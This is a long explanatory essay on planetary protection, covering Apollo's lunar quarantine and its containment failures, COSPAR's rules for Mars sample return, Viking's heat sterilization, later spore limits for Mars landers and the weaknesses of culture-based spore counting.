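The Outer Space Treaty's duty to protect Earth from extraterrestrial matter first became important for the United States, which planned to bring astronauts and rocks back from the Moon before the end of 1969.

The Space Science Board warned NASA about returned samples in 1960, and in 1962 it recommended a quarantine for astronauts too. According to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001), NASA took little notice until Senator Margaret Chase Smith raised the subject at a budget hearing in April 1963. In July 1964 the National Academy of Sciences held a conference on the danger. Its report said that people had to presume back contamination was possible. A lunar organism might kill life on Earth, or overgrow it as crabgrass takes over a lawn.

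Officials guessed at the odds that Apollo would bring back deadly material. George Mueller, head of NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight, told Congress in March 1966 that they were "one in a hundred million". At a later hearing he put them at one in a billion and called this the biologists' best estimate. It is hard to see what evidence could have supported either figure, but no member of Congress wanted to go on record against protecting Earth, and Congress approved the money for a quarantine laboratory.

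### A committee that NASA could veto

The Public Health Service and the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior all had legal powers over imported threats to people, crops or wildlife. NASA offered them places on an advisory committee, but they refused to be only advisers, so the body that began work in 1966 was called the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination. NASA and the National Academy of Sciences also had seats. David Sencer, who ran the federal disease control center in Atlanta, chaired it.

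In theory, the Public Health Service could have refused to let the astronauts back into the country. NASA spent more than 18 months negotiating this power away. Under an agreement signed in August 1967, the regulators would do nothing that affected the lunar program unless the committee, which included NASA, agreed unanimously. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before compromising containment, except when the safe conduct of the mission required it. Meltzer points out that this exception could have covered almost any decision NASA made.

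### The Lunar Receiving Laboratory

The Lunar Receiving Laboratory started in February 1964 as a proposal for a clean room about ten feet square, meant to keep the lunar samples from being contaminated on Earth. By October 1965 the plan had grown to 86,000 square feet, because the laboratory also had to protect Earth from any contamination brought back from the Moon. One half was for the samples and the other for the crew and their spacecraft.

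Technicians in Houston were to handle the rocks in glove boxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Some boxes held a vacuum, so the gloves had to be thick enough to withstand atmospheric pressure, which made small tools hard to use. Biologists would have about 60 days to test lunar material on seedlings, cell cultures and animals. Geologists complained that the 554-page test plan wasted precious rock. The biologists disagreed about whether to look for any organism or only for infectious ones.

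The crew would live in the laboratory under medical observation. If the tests found nothing, the crew could leave 21 days after its first exposure to lunar dust.

The laboratory was not ready for the quarantine. An inspection in late 1968 listed 72 mandatory changes and 91 desirable ones. During a full rehearsal in March 1969, every laboratory in the building had at least one break in containment. Sencer wrote to NASA's administrator that the regulators could not certify the building without drastic changes, and listed 22 things to fix.

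One engineer, John Hodge, suggested testing the barriers with the microbe that causes Q fever, an illness that incapacitates people for several days. The committee advised against it because a leak could have made much of Houston ill. Inspectors visited in late May, but nobody went back to check that NASA had made the changes they asked for. Instead, the person in charge of each area signed a certificate of readiness. The last of them signed less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down.

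### Opening the hatch at sea

The committee wanted a ship to lift the capsule out of the Pacific unopened, with the astronauts inside. NASA's engineers had good reasons to object. They estimated that an eight-foot swell could put a 44,000-pound load on a crane with a 32,000-pound limit. The capsule could also swing into the side of the ship, and with its vents closed it would soon become dangerously hot.

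Filtering the vented air was another option. A filter that caught 99.9% of bacteria would have cut the airflow by about 83%. A fan strong enough to restore the airflow would have needed 325 watts instead of 15 and added about 470 pounds.

NASA decided to clean the cabin on the way home. The astronauts would vacuum up dust, and the air would circulate through lithium hydroxide canisters 180 times a day. Each pass was supposed to remove 43 to 50% of the particles. NASA's model predicted that after 63 hours only about 10⁻⁹⁰ percent of the original particles would be left, which is effectively none. But the model covered only airborne dust. Dust that clung to suits and walls never reached the canisters, and the committee gave it little weight.

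In May 1969 the two sides agreed that the astronauts would also wear biological isolation garments, head-to-toe nylon suits with respirators. The respirators were meant to trap 99.98% of exhaled particles as small as 0.3 micrometres.

On 24 July swimmers passed the garments through the hatch and sprayed disinfectant around it. The crew put them on, climbed into a raft and flew by helicopter to the aircraft carrier USS *Hornet*. There they entered the mobile quarantine facility, a modified Airstream trailer that could isolate six people for ten days. Fans kept the pressure lower inside than outside so that any leak would draw air inward, and filters cleaned the exhaust air. The trailer travelled to Houston by ship, aircraft and truck with the crew still inside.

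The respirators filtered the astronauts' breath on the short trip to the ship, but the capsule had already vented air they had breathed for three days. Wolf Vishniac, the Academy's representative on the committee, had argued that this made the rest of the quarantine pointless. He suggested that swimmers fit a filter and a powered fan over the vents, but NASA thought this too dangerous in the open sea. Sencer protested in writing that NASA's plan violated "the concept of containment", then accepted it.

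Whether NASA was right to put the crew first depends on how likely an outbreak was and how many people it would have killed, and nobody had the evidence to settle either question. With Mueller's higher figure, and an organism that killed all 3.6 billion people then alive, the expected loss from an outbreak is 36 lives. If lifting the capsule had a 1 in 100 chance of killing the three astronauts, the expected loss from lifting it was 0.03 lives. Opening the hatch was then the wrong choice if it caused even a thousandth of the total danger. But with Mueller's lower figure, and an outbreak that killed one person in a thousand, the expected loss from an outbreak falls to 0.0036 lives and NASA's choice looks right. Meltzer's explanation is that NASA's staff knew the astronauts personally and hardly anyone believed in the microbes.

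### What went wrong, and what officials knew

Containment failed, or could easily have failed, at several other points:

- The astronauts found saltwater inside their isolation garments, which suggests that the garments leaked.
- Equipment failures in the laboratory exposed workers to lunar material. Carter counts two breaks in containment and six people quarantined as a result.
- Plans for a fire or a medical emergency involved breaking isolation. An astronaut seriously ill with a lunar infection might therefore have been taken out of quarantine because of it.

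The historian Degroot (2023) used archival records in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* and describes the laboratory's containment as much worse than Carter does. Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck* reports that he found 24 exposed workers, four times Carter's number. Fast Company Middle East quotes him as writing that "numerous containment breaches" would probably have exposed Earth's life to lunar microorganisms if any had existed.

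The records also show that the scientists at the 1964 conference agreed a quarantine was necessary but would probably fail. They hoped it would slow an organism's escape until someone found a countermeasure. A NASA official wrote in 1965 that the agency was morally obliged to prevent contamination even if this changed the mission's weight, cost or schedule. Degroot concludes that NASA officials knew the quarantine probably wouldn't stop a dangerous organism, yet told the public that they could protect the planet.

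This is a more serious charge than poor engineering. A quarantine that only gains time can still be worth having, and NASA could have defended it on that basis. By promising more, NASA made it harder for outsiders to ask whether a safer recovery was worth a delay.

### Why the quarantine ended

Apollo 12's crew wore ordinary flight suits and respirators for the trip to the trailer, because the committee had waived the isolation garments. According to a timeline from the National Academies, the committee advised NASA early in 1970, after two landings, to stop quarantining crews. The committee still wanted the rocks tested and kept behind barriers, partly because the barriers protected the samples. The Space Science Board reviewed the policy that February and saw no reason to end the quarantine. NASA kept it through Apollo 14, which flew in January 1971, and officials decided to drop it that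 May.

By then biologists had tested lunar material from three landing sites without finding anything alive or harmful, which was a good reason to relax the rule. In Degroot's words, the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed". The astronauts' good health doesn't show whether it worked, because there was nothing to contain. The ripped gloves and failed rehearsals are better evidence, and they suggest that it would not have worked.

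### The rule for material from Mars

COSPAR no longer requires containment for lunar samples, but it does for anything from Mars. Under its 2026 policy, a Mars sample-return mission is a restricted Earth return. COSPAR expects the following:

1. The spacecraft must leave Earth about as clean as one looking for life on Mars, to avoid false positives.
2. The mission must "break the chain of contact" with Mars. Everything exposed to unsterilized Martian particles has to be sterilized or sealed in before it reaches the Earth-Moon system.
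3. The returning capsule must not break up or burst on landing. COSPAR calls this an absolute prohibition of destructive impact.
4. Unsterilized samples must stay in containment while scientists promptly test them with the most sensitive methods available.
5. Scientists may distribute a sample only after tests for life and biological hazards, or after a proven sterilization process. If they find something non-terrestrial that replicates, the material stays contained unless they sterilize it.

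If the container seems to have failed on the way home and nobody can sterilize the sample, the mission must abandon the sample. Apollo could not have done this because its samples travelled with the crew. A crewed mission to Mars would face the same problem. COSPAR asks for a crew quarantine during and after such a mission, but accepts that people working on the surface cannot do everything inside closed systems.

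The testing step has a weakness that the Apollo biologists would recognize, because a clean result from a test for familiar kinds of life would not rule out an unfamiliar kind. COSPAR concedes that a universal hazard test "might not be credible" unless scientists first look for evidence of life in the samples. They can design a realistic test once they have an organism to study.

COSPAR's policy sets no maximum chance of a leak. In the best-known proposal, a European Science Foundation study group recommended in 2012 that the chance of a single unsterilized particle of 0.01 micrometres or more reaching Earth's environment be less than 1 in a million. The group based the size on the smallest known particles that carry genes between microbes. The 1 in a million limit was a judgement about acceptable risk, since nobody could calculate how much harm a Martian organism might do.

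The 2012 target is far stricter than anything Apollo attempted. If an astronaut had breathed out a million particles of 0.3 micrometres, a respirator working as specified would have let about 200 through. The 2012 target would allow only a tiny chance of releasing a single particle, even one as small as a thirtieth of that width. Engineers could show that they met the target only by calculation, as with the 1964 limit for landers. They would base the calculation on tests of seals and parachutes and on estimates of human error. Apollo's record suggests that human error would be the hardest to estimate.

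### Who will bring samples back first

The United States and Europe had planned to bring samples back from Mars together. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, has collected at least 33 samples. A NASA lander was to launch them from Mars, and a European orbiter was to carry them to Earth. The estimated cost reached about $11 billion, and the samples were expected in 2040. A later review concluded that $8 billion and 2035 were feasible (David 2026, *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*).

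Congress ended the plan in its 2026 budget. Payload's *House Minibus Bill Would Kill Mars Sample Return* quotes the lawmakers' report: "The agreement does not support the existing Mars Sample Return (MSR) program." Aerospace America reported that the European Space Agency then began to reconsider its orbiter. Space Odyssey Hub's *Mars Sample Return* lists the orbiter as proposed for cancellation, with its design going to a European science mission.

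A new NASA team will start work in January 2027 and spend about a year comparing ways to fetch the samples from Mars. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (2026) reports that the team will also consider whether NASA can remove some of the mission's constraints.

China is therefore likely to be the first to bring back samples from Mars. It plans to launch Tianwen-3 on two rockets around 2028 and return roughly 500 grams in 2031. Its engineers say they follow COSPAR's guidelines, which commits China in principle to contain and test the samples, but the guidelines set no leak rate that outsiders could hold it to.

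A receiving laboratory also takes years to prepare. NASA took more than five years to go from its first proposal to a certified laboratory for Apollo, and the laboratory still leaked. Mueller admitted to Congress that NASA should have seen the need three years sooner. Tianwen-3's samples are due in about five years.

Some people would rather keep Martian material off Earth altogether. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* describes a campaign for a containment laboratory on the Moon. A leak there would be far from Earth's ecosystems, but the samples would need the same containment as on Earth, because COSPAR treats Earth and the Moon as a single system so that people can travel freely between them.

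### Martian rocks that arrive by themselves

Asteroid impacts blast rocks off Mars, and some of them land on Earth. Nobody has traced any harm to these meteorites. If Mars has microbes, some may already have reached Earth this way, so bringing back half a kilogram of samples would add little risk.

Some evidence suggests that living things could survive the landing. Cassie Conley had an experiment aboard the space shuttle *Columbia* when it broke up during re-entry in 2003. She writes in her foreword to Meltzer's history that many of her animals were still alive when her team opened the recovered hardware months later. The animals had some protection, however, and had not spent long in space.

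COSPAR accepts the meteorite argument for asteroids, comets and icy worlds. It asks six questions about each, including whether Earth already naturally receives "material equivalent to a sample returned from the target body". A confident yes to any of them exempts the samples from containment. Similar reasoning helped to clear Japan's samples from Phobos. But COSPAR does not apply these questions to Mars, whose samples are always restricted.

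The main reply is that a meteorite goes through much harsher conditions than a sealed sample would. A meteorite has survived a violent launch and then, usually, hundreds of thousands of years or more of vacuum and radiation. A spacecraft would bring its samples to Earth shielded and intact, within months or years. Perseverance has also selected rocks that might preserve signs of life, including sediment from an ancient lake, and soft sediment is less likely than hard volcanic rock to survive being blasted into space. The lack of known harm from meteorites is also weak evidence of safety, because people might not recognize damage that a Martian organism did millions of years ago.

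The argument is strongest for tough microbes living deep inside hard rock, because meteorites would already have carried them to Earth many times. For these microbes, it greatly reduces the plausible risk from a new sample. It is much weaker for fragile organisms in soft sediment, which might reach Earth alive only in a sealed tube.

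## Viking's heat sterilization and the easing of Mars lander rules

No mission has brought samples back from Mars, so nobody has had to apply the rules for containing them. But NASA has applied rules for landers sent to Mars since the two Viking landers of 1975. According to Meltzer, nobody had designed a planetary lander for full sterilization before Viking.

NASA had to keep each launch's chance of contaminating Mars below 1 in 10,000 and keep Earth microbes out of the instruments that would look for Martian life. A robotic arm would scoop up soil and pass it through a sifter to those instruments. The National Academies' *Additional Related Information*, an appendix to a 1992 report, explains that engineers had no realistic way to isolate the life detectors, so they had to sterilize the entire lander. NASA chose dry heat because gas could not reach microbes inside parts and steam would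 have ruined the electronics.

### Building a lander that could survive an oven

Each lander had about 61,000 parts. From the mid-1960s JPL tested more than 40,000 parts of 262 types to see which still worked after heating. When parts failed, engineers looked for substitutes or designed new ones:

- Silver-zinc batteries leaked after heating, so NASA used nickel-cadmium batteries, which were heavier for the energy they stored.
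- Engineers built a new tape recorder almost entirely from metal, including the tape. They used dry lubricants because oil broke down in the heat.
- Some solders became brittle and cracked, and bolts could work loose if they expanded at a different rate from their nuts.
- The computer's memory used wires two-thousandths of an inch thick, which were sensitive to heat, so engineers had to build in a way to compensate.

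Suppliers heated many components before delivery. This showed that the parts could take the heat, and it killed microbes sealed inside them. Martin Marietta, the main contractor, then assembled the landers in clean rooms in Denver, where technicians regularly cleaned the surfaces because a lander with fewer microbes would need less heating. At NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida, staff took each lander apart, checked it and put it back together. They swabbed at least 250 patches for each microbe count and used the results to decide how long to heat the lander.

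The life-detection biologists wanted less than a 1 in a million chance of contaminating their experiments, a stricter standard than NASA's rules required. The manufacturer baked the life-detection package separately at 120°C for 54 hours and shipped it in a sterilized nylon bag.

Engineers also had to avoid spoiling the soil the lander would sample. In one test, a landing engine dug a four-foot crater in soil like that expected on Mars. Martin Marietta replaced each engine's single nozzle with 18 small ones, which reduced the disturbance by a factor of at least 20.

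### Thirty hours at 111.7°C

Technicians sealed each lander, with its heat shield and parachute, inside a bioshield, a shell of coated fiberglass cloth 0.13 millimetres thick supported by aluminium tubes. Air pressure inside stayed higher than outside, so air would flow out through any leak.

Some staff had proposed heating individual parts to as much as 145°C, but electronics engineers doubted that their components would survive. Lower temperatures were gentler, but killing the same share of microbes took ten times as long at 104°C as at 125°C. NASA chose to heat the finished landers at 111.7°C for 30 hours, counted from when the coldest contaminated point reached that temperature.

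Heating the capsule only from outside would have baked the outer parts for far too long before the middle was hot enough, so engineers pumped hot gas, mostly nitrogen, directly into the lander. In June 1975 one capsule spent more than 43 hours in the chamber and the other almost 50, including time to warm up and cool down. The bioshields stayed closed until the spacecraft had left Earth's atmosphere.

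Later rules count the baking as reducing the spores on each lander's surfaces by a factor of 10,000, from 300,000 to 30.

Nobody counted those 30 spores, because opening the bioshield would have let microbes back in and swabs would probably have missed the spores. On a lander with 1,000 square metres of surface, 250 swabs of four square inches each would have had about a 1 in 50 chance of touching one. COSPAR still has missions calculate how many spores remain after treatment from the count beforehand and the treatment's known effect.

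After landing, but before taking in any soil, the life-detection instruments found no sign of contamination. This is good evidence that the instrument package was clean, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the lander.

The heat probably did some damage. During the final baking, one lander developed a leak in its gas chromatograph mass spectrometer, the instrument for identifying organic compounds. Replacing the instrument would have meant opening the bioshield and baking the lander again, and NASA might have missed its launch window. Dale Rushneck, the instrument's technical manager, calculated that the leak would spoil only the most sensitive measurements, so NASA left the instrument in place. The other lander's instrument eventually failed on Mars after an electrical discharge. Rushneck suspected that heat had weakened the instrument's insulation, but nobody has proved this.

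Sterilization also limited how Viking could look for life. The biologists could not include glucose, which most known organisms can use as food, because it would have broken down in the oven. They also dropped an experiment that needed an enzyme.

The National Academies appendix gives a more favorable account, stating that "no instruments failed" and that sterilization caused no problems. Meltzer's is more detailed and believable. Even so, both landers worked much longer than planned, and the search for tougher parts may have helped.

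### Why the rules became easier

After Viking's landers found a dry surface with strong oxidants, the National Research Council estimated in a 1978 review that Earth microbes had less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of growing on most of the Martian surface.

Deeper soil might be free of oxidants, but it was also colder. Scientists at the time knew of no Earth microbe that grew below −15°C, and they estimated that soil in the northern hemisphere never got warmer than about −35°C at a depth of 4 centimetres, or −50°C at 24 centimetres. The review concluded that landers exploring areas away from the poles for the first time did not need a final baking. Ben Clark, a scientist at Lockheed Martin, told Meltzer that this conclusion did not apply to missions whose main aim was to find life.

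This was a lot to conclude from two landers that had sampled a few square metres of soil, no deeper than 6 centimetres. The case for generalizing was that the two sites gave similar results despite being far apart, and that infrared maps from orbit showed no warm areas. The scientists acknowledged that the maps could have missed small ones.

In 1990, with new landers planned, NASA asked the National Research Council to reconsider the question. The council replied in 1992 with a report whose main chapter is the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*. The task group agreed unanimously that the growth of Earth organisms on Mars was "not a significant hazard". It considered severe cuts in the number of microbes "no longer paramount" if made solely to prevent growth.

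The group still wanted clean landers, because scientists could now detect single cells and even dead microbes could mislead them. It expected an unsterilized lander to contaminate its immediate surroundings, and advised against ever looking for life where one had landed. It recommended at least Viking's level of sterilization for landers looking for living Martian organisms. For other landers, it considered Viking's cleaning and clean-room assembly enough.

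Down To Earth's *Keeping Mars clean* (1992) reported that European officials were relieved, because they had feared that strict standards would raise the cost of Marsnet, a planned project to study Martian weather and earthquakes. In 1994, COSPAR adopted the distinction, putting landers without life-detection instruments in Category IVa and those with them in Category IVb.

This distinction makes sense only if Earth microbes are very unlikely to grow on Mars. Microbes on a weather station are as likely to multiply as microbes on a lander that looks for life, so both landers would need baking if growth were the main danger. If growth is almost impossible, contamination mostly threatens experiments that look for life, so the lander carrying them needs the most protection.

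Category IVb therefore requires scientists to do something they already have a strong reason to do, as Viking's biologists showed by setting themselves a tougher standard. Slides from COSPAR's panel list removing the special category for life detection as a possible topic, but the panel had not reached a consensus on it. The 2026 policy keeps the category, and one reason to do so is that a false discovery could also burden other people's missions.

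### The current limits and later landers

COSPAR's 2026 limits for Mars landers are:

| | Category IVa | Category IVb |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | No instruments for finding living organisms | Life detection and sample return |
| Average on surfaces | 300 spores per square metre | Same |
| Total on surfaces | 300,000 spores | 30 spores, on the whole lander or on the hardware that handles samples |
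| Total, including between and inside parts | 500,000 spores | Same |

A Category IVb mission may have to go below 30 if its instruments are especially sensitive. If engineers sterilize only the hardware that collects, moves and analyses samples, they must also keep microbes from getting back onto it. This option can spare a mission from baking an entire lander as NASA did for Viking. (Landers bound for places where microbes might grow, in Category IVc, face a similar limit of 30.)

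A JPL engineer says in Spaceflight Now's *Rovers undergo biological tests, cleaning before launch* that the 300,000 spores allowed on a lander would fit on the head of a large pin. For large spacecraft, this limit on the total is stricter than the limit per square metre. The spacecraft that carried the rovers Spirit and Opportunity each had about 4,500 square metres of surface, so they could average only 67 spores per square metre.

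NASA's later landers have reported counts well below the surface limit:

| Lander | Launch | Spores on landed surfaces | Share of the 300,000 limit | Spores per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Pathfinder | 1996 | 29,000 | 10% | 15 |
| Curiosity | 2011 | 56,400 | 19% | 22 |
| Perseverance | 2020 | 38,600 | 13% | Not given |

The Pathfinder figures come from the National Academies, and the Curiosity figures come from *Stratosphere Conditions Inactivate Bacterial Endospores from a Mars Spacecraft Assembly Facility*. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* (2023) reports that the Perseverance team collected more than 16,000 biological samples during assembly. It gives a total of 373,000 spores, only 25% below the overall limit of 500,000. For that mission, the total limit was much harder to meet than the surface limit.

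None of the three went through Viking's full treatment. Technicians wiped Pathfinder's surfaces with alcohol or treated them with dry heat. For Curiosity, they baked only selected components, at 110 to 146°C for up to 144 hours (NASA, 2012).

### Curiosity's drill bits

Curiosity met its spore limits, but its team departed from the agreed plan. NASA had proposed the rover in 2004 under a category that would have let it explore places with ice or water. That category required engineers to sterilize everything that would touch the ground, including the six wheels and the drill bits. According to Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup*, the original plan was to keep the bits in a sterile box until the rover had landed, then have the robotic arm fit them to the drill one at a time.

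About six months before launch, engineers began to worry that a rough landing could damage the mechanism for loading the bits. They opened the box in a near-sterile room and mounted one bit on the drill so the rover would have at least one usable bit. They also tested all the bits for organic contamination, which was another departure from the plan.

NASA's rules required them to tell Cassie Conley, the planetary protection officer, before opening the box. They did not tell her, and she found out too late to restore the original arrangement. "They shouldn't have done it without telling me," she says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists fear Curiosity rover drill bits could contaminate Mars*. On 1 November 2011, 25 days before launch, she had the mission reclassified so that Curiosity could touch the Martian surface only where there was no ice or water.

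David Lavery, a NASA program executive, defended the engineers' decision. Ice or water was unlikely near the surface at the landing site, Gale Crater, and the team had weighed that chance against the risk of being unable to drill at all. This was a reasonable trade, and Conley agreed that the result was fine in this case. She objected that the engineers had made the decision without involving the person responsible for it.

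Conley later said in an interview published by WKNO FM (2012) that Curiosity had not violated any planetary protection requirements, because a rover at Gale Crater had to be clean but not sterile. The rover complied because NASA had changed the mission's category to suit the hardware. The unsealed bits would have been a problem under the original category.

Because of the change, Curiosity lost its permission to touch ice or water. John Rummel, Conley's predecessor, joked that if the rover found any, its team would be told to turn around.

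### Whether 300,000 had its own justification

A Viking lander carried 300,000 spores before it was sterilized, and launching it in that condition would have far exceeded the risk NASA allowed. After 1992, that level of cleanliness was enough for any lander that was not looking for life or visiting a special region. Scientists had become much less worried about Earth microbes growing on Mars, and Viking's preparation offered a ready-made standard.

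The 1992 task group called Viking's levels "a reasonable standard". It thought the levels erred on the side of caution and would not restrict exploration too much, but it did not calculate that 300,000 was the right number.

In a note, COSPAR's current policy attributes the limits to "the evolution of a probability-based approach" and cites the 1992 report, which suggests a firmer basis. But that report recommended abandoning the approach, and its sample calculation gave a very different answer. The National Academies task group started with the 1978 figure of a 1 in 10 billion chance that a microbe would grow on Mars. It multiplied this by about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the microbe would survive the journey and get out onto the surface. The result was a 1 in 100 trillion chance of each microbe contaminating Mars.

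At that rate, a lander could carry 100 billion microbes and still meet COSPAR's limit of 1 in 1,000. A spacecraft with 100 square metres of surface would then have 100,000 microbes on every square centimetre. The group offered the calculation to show how little such numbers meant, and was not proposing dirtier landers.

The calculation includes all microbes, while the rules count only spores. According to *Shock-Impacts and Vibrational g-Forces Can Dislodge Bacillus spp. Spores from Spacecraft Surfaces*, a spacecraft's total may be up to 1,000 times the spore limit. A lander with 300,000 spores might therefore carry 300 million microbes, still less than 1/300 of the number the calculation allowed. The 300,000-spore limit was thus far stricter than necessary under the 1978 assumptions, although it was far too loose under Viking's.

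The group's concern about dead material does not explain the number either, because spore counts leave out dead cells and baking kills microbes without removing them.

The best defence of the limit is that it was practical, since NASA knew how to build a lander that clean and a fixed number gave engineers a clear target. But these reasons would justify many other numbers equally well. Pathfinder, Curiosity and Perseverance would all have met a surface limit five times stricter.

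## Counting spores as a stand-in for harm

The spore counts NASA reported for Pathfinder, Curiosity and Perseverance come from a laboratory test developed for Viking. COSPAR defines its limits for Mars landers by the same test, so a microbe that does not grow in it does not count toward those limits.

### From a swab to a colony

NASA's current handbook describes the test in detail:

1. A technician rubs a damp cotton swab over up to 25 square centimetres of the spacecraft, going over the area in three directions. For areas of up to a square metre, the technician uses a polyester wipe while a colleague opens and closes the containers.
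2. Laboratory staff shake the swab in 10 millilitres of water, or the wipe in 200 millilitres of rinse solution. Two minutes in an ultrasonic bath then loosen more of the microbes.
3. They hold the liquid at 80°C for 15 minutes, which kills most microbes that are not spores, and cool it on ice.
4. They mix some of the liquid with melted agar, a nutrient jelly, in shallow dishes. They must use at least 80% of the liquid from a swab but only 25% from a wipe, which is already enough to fill 13 dishes.
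5. They keep the dishes at 32°C for 72 hours and count the colonies, the visible spots that grow from single spores or clumps of them.

Staff also check the dishes after 24 and 48 hours, because colonies can merge as they grow. In one handbook example, a dish that grew 12 colonies shows only eight at the end.

For every ten swab samples, someone waves an unused swab through the air and sends it to the laboratory with the rest. If colonies grow from it, microbes probably got in during sampling or handling. Another control contains a known number of spores, to confirm that the dishes can grow them.

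### From colonies to a whole lander

Most samples grow nothing. Benardini and Venkateswaran (2016), in *Application of the ATP assay to rapidly assess cleanliness of spacecraft surfaces*, report that only 22 of 272 samples from Curiosity's spacecraft grew spores (3 of the 205 swabs and 19 of the 67 wipes). All six samples from the heat shield grew spores, but only three of the 105 from the rover did. The 272 samples averaged 9.2 spores per square metre, while the average for the whole mission was 22, so the choice of samples can more than double the estimate.

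To estimate the density of spores, engineers divide the number of colonies by an effective area:

Spores per square metre = colonies ÷ (area sampled × fraction of liquid plated × fraction of spores recovered)

The last factor is necessary because swabs and wipes leave some spores behind. Viking's engineers assumed that swabbing recovered half the spores, so they doubled the first lander's count from about 160 per square metre to about 320. DiNicola, Seuylemezian, Guan and colleagues (2023) studied this factor in *Modeling of recovery efficiency of sampling devices used in planetary protection*. They also note that time and money limit engineers to sampling part of a spacecraft.

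An example shows how much the calculation matters. Suppose a lander has 2,000 square metres of surface and technicians sample 50 of them with 100 wipes. Ninety wipes grow nothing, nine grow one colony each and one grows 11, for a total of 20. The laboratory plates a quarter of the liquid, and the wipes recover half of the spores.

| Method | Spores per square metre | Spores on the lander |
|---|---|---|
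| Colonies divided by area wiped | 0.4 | 800 |
| Corrected for unplated liquid | 1.6 | 3,200 |
| Also corrected for unrecovered spores | 3.2 | 6,400 |
| Upper limit with 95% confidence, Poisson method | 4.6 | 9,300 |
| Upper limit with 95% confidence, Gaussian method | 6.2 | 12,300 |

The Poisson method assumes that spores land at random and independently of each other. That looks doubtful here, because one wipe picked up more than half of the colonies. The Gaussian method uses the variation between wipes, so it allows for clumping, but it assumes a bell curve, which fits poorly when 90 of 100 results are zero. The estimate also depends on which spots the technicians happened to wipe. If they had missed the dirtiest one, the corrected estimate would have been 2,900 instead of 6,400.

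All of these figures are below 5% of the 300,000 spores that a lander may carry on its surfaces, so the choice of method would not affect whether this lander passed. The choice matters more for a small part that engineers can swab only a few times. If ten swabs all grow no colonies, the basic formula gives a density of zero. But the swabs cover only 250 square centimetres, and the two corrections reduce the effective area to 100. A part with 300 spores per square metre, the highest average that COSPAR allows, would still have a 5% chance of producing no colonies.

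NASA's handbook suggests that a Bayesian method, which combines new samples with earlier evidence, may describe this uncertainty better. If similar parts had yielded two colonies from an effective area of 1,000 square centimetres, or 20 spores per square metre, a standard Bayesian calculation would give about 18 for the new part. That is more believable than zero, but the estimate comes almost entirely from the earlier parts. The handbook calls for each mission to propose and justify a method, so two teams could report different totals from identical colony counts.

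### Spores that nobody can swab

Swabs cannot reach spores inside a piece of foam or between two bolted plates. Engineers usually estimate these from the type of material and the conditions in which the manufacturer worked. NASA's technical standard gives the densities they should assume:

| Location | Assumed number of organisms |
|---|---|
| Inside electronic parts | 3 to 150 per cubic centimetre |
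| Inside nonmetallic materials, on average | 130 per cubic centimetre |
| Enclosed surfaces from a clean room with biological controls | 500 to 5,000 per square metre |
| Enclosed surfaces from a clean room that controls only particles | 5,000 to 100,000 per square metre |
| Enclosed surfaces from an uncontrolled workshop | 100,000 to 1,000,000 per square metre |

Engineers must use the top of each range unless they have tested the material or can document how the supplier made it. They can also claim a reduction for an approved treatment such as heating.

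Most of a mission's total can come from these assumptions. At 130 organisms per cubic centimetre, less than four litres of plastic, paint, foam and glue would use up the overall limit of 500,000 spores, if every organism counted as a spore. Before sterilization, the first Viking lander had an estimated 254,000 spores on its surfaces, 155,000 inside materials and about 1,500 between joined parts. Perseverance's total was almost ten times the count on its landed surfaces, so most of the spores were probably in places nobody could sample.

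The high assumed values make a mission less likely to underestimate its enclosed spores. They also mean that a team close to the overall limit may gain more from testing its glue or finding better records than from cleaning the spacecraft.

### From a count to damage

The purpose of the limit is to protect the search for life, and several steps separate that from a number of colonies:

| Step | Evidence |
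|---|---|
| From colonies to spores on the lander | Fairly good for surfaces, because laboratories can measure recovery. Weak for enclosed spores. |
| From spores to all living microbes | Weak. The ratio may be anywhere from about 10 to 1,000. |
| From microbes at launch to survivors on Mars | Moderate. Researchers can simulate the journey in a laboratory. |
| From survivors to growth | Very weak. Nobody has measured the chance of growth on Mars. |
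| From growth to damage to science | Argument only. Nobody has observed it. |

The lower ratio in the second row comes from NASA's standard, under which engineers multiply its assumed surface densities of spores by 10 to estimate other microbes. The higher ratio is the upper estimate in *Shock-Impacts and Vibrational g-Forces Can Dislodge Bacillus spp. Spores from Spacecraft Surfaces*, which also estimates that the cruise to Mars cuts the number of living microbes by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

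With these figures, a lander with 300,000 spores would leave Earth with between 3 million and 300 million living microbes, of which between 3,000 and 30 million would survive the cruise. The highest estimate of survivors is 10,000 times the lowest, and that range doesn't include uncertainty about the chance of growth, for which official estimates once varied by a factor of 10 billion.

The count is more useful for comparing missions. In the contamination formula, halving the number of microbes halves the risk. If two similar landers go to similar places, the one with fewer spores is probably safer, provided that both carry about the same mix of microbes, which the test cannot show.

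The test also misses dead organisms and loose DNA. Partly for that reason, *Metagenomic Methods for Addressing NASA's Planetary Protection Policy Requirements on Future Missions* (Green, Torok, Allen and colleagues, 2023), a NASA workshop report, describes the test as insufficient on its own for missions that look for life or return samples.

### Microbes that do not grow in the dish

The National Academies warned in 2006 that culture methods miss as many as 99% of the microbes in a population. The figure comes from 1997 work on genetic surveys, which identify microbes from their DNA without growing them. If it applied to a spacecraft, the true number of microbes could be 100 times the number grown in a laboratory. But it is an upper figure for microbial populations in general and was not measured on a lander. The Academies inferred from it that the spore test would miss most heat-resistant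 organisms on a spacecraft.

The conditions in the dish are a more serious problem than the percentage. The agar is warm, wet, rich in food and exposed to oxygen, while Mars is cold and dry, with almost no oxygen. The dishes are kept at 32°C, which is 60 degrees warmer than the −28°C that COSPAR uses as the lowest temperature at which Earth microbes might multiply. A microbe that could grow in cold, salty water on Mars might not grow at 32°C, and many of the microbes that do grow at 32°C could not grow on Mars. The test could therefore miss the few microbes that could contaminate Mars and count mostly harmless ones.

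NASA has known about this gap since at least 2010, when its *Handbook for the Microbial Examination of Space Hardware* stated that it had no procedures for certain microbes that might survive in space, including salt-loving ones, and that such procedures would be added "as warranted".

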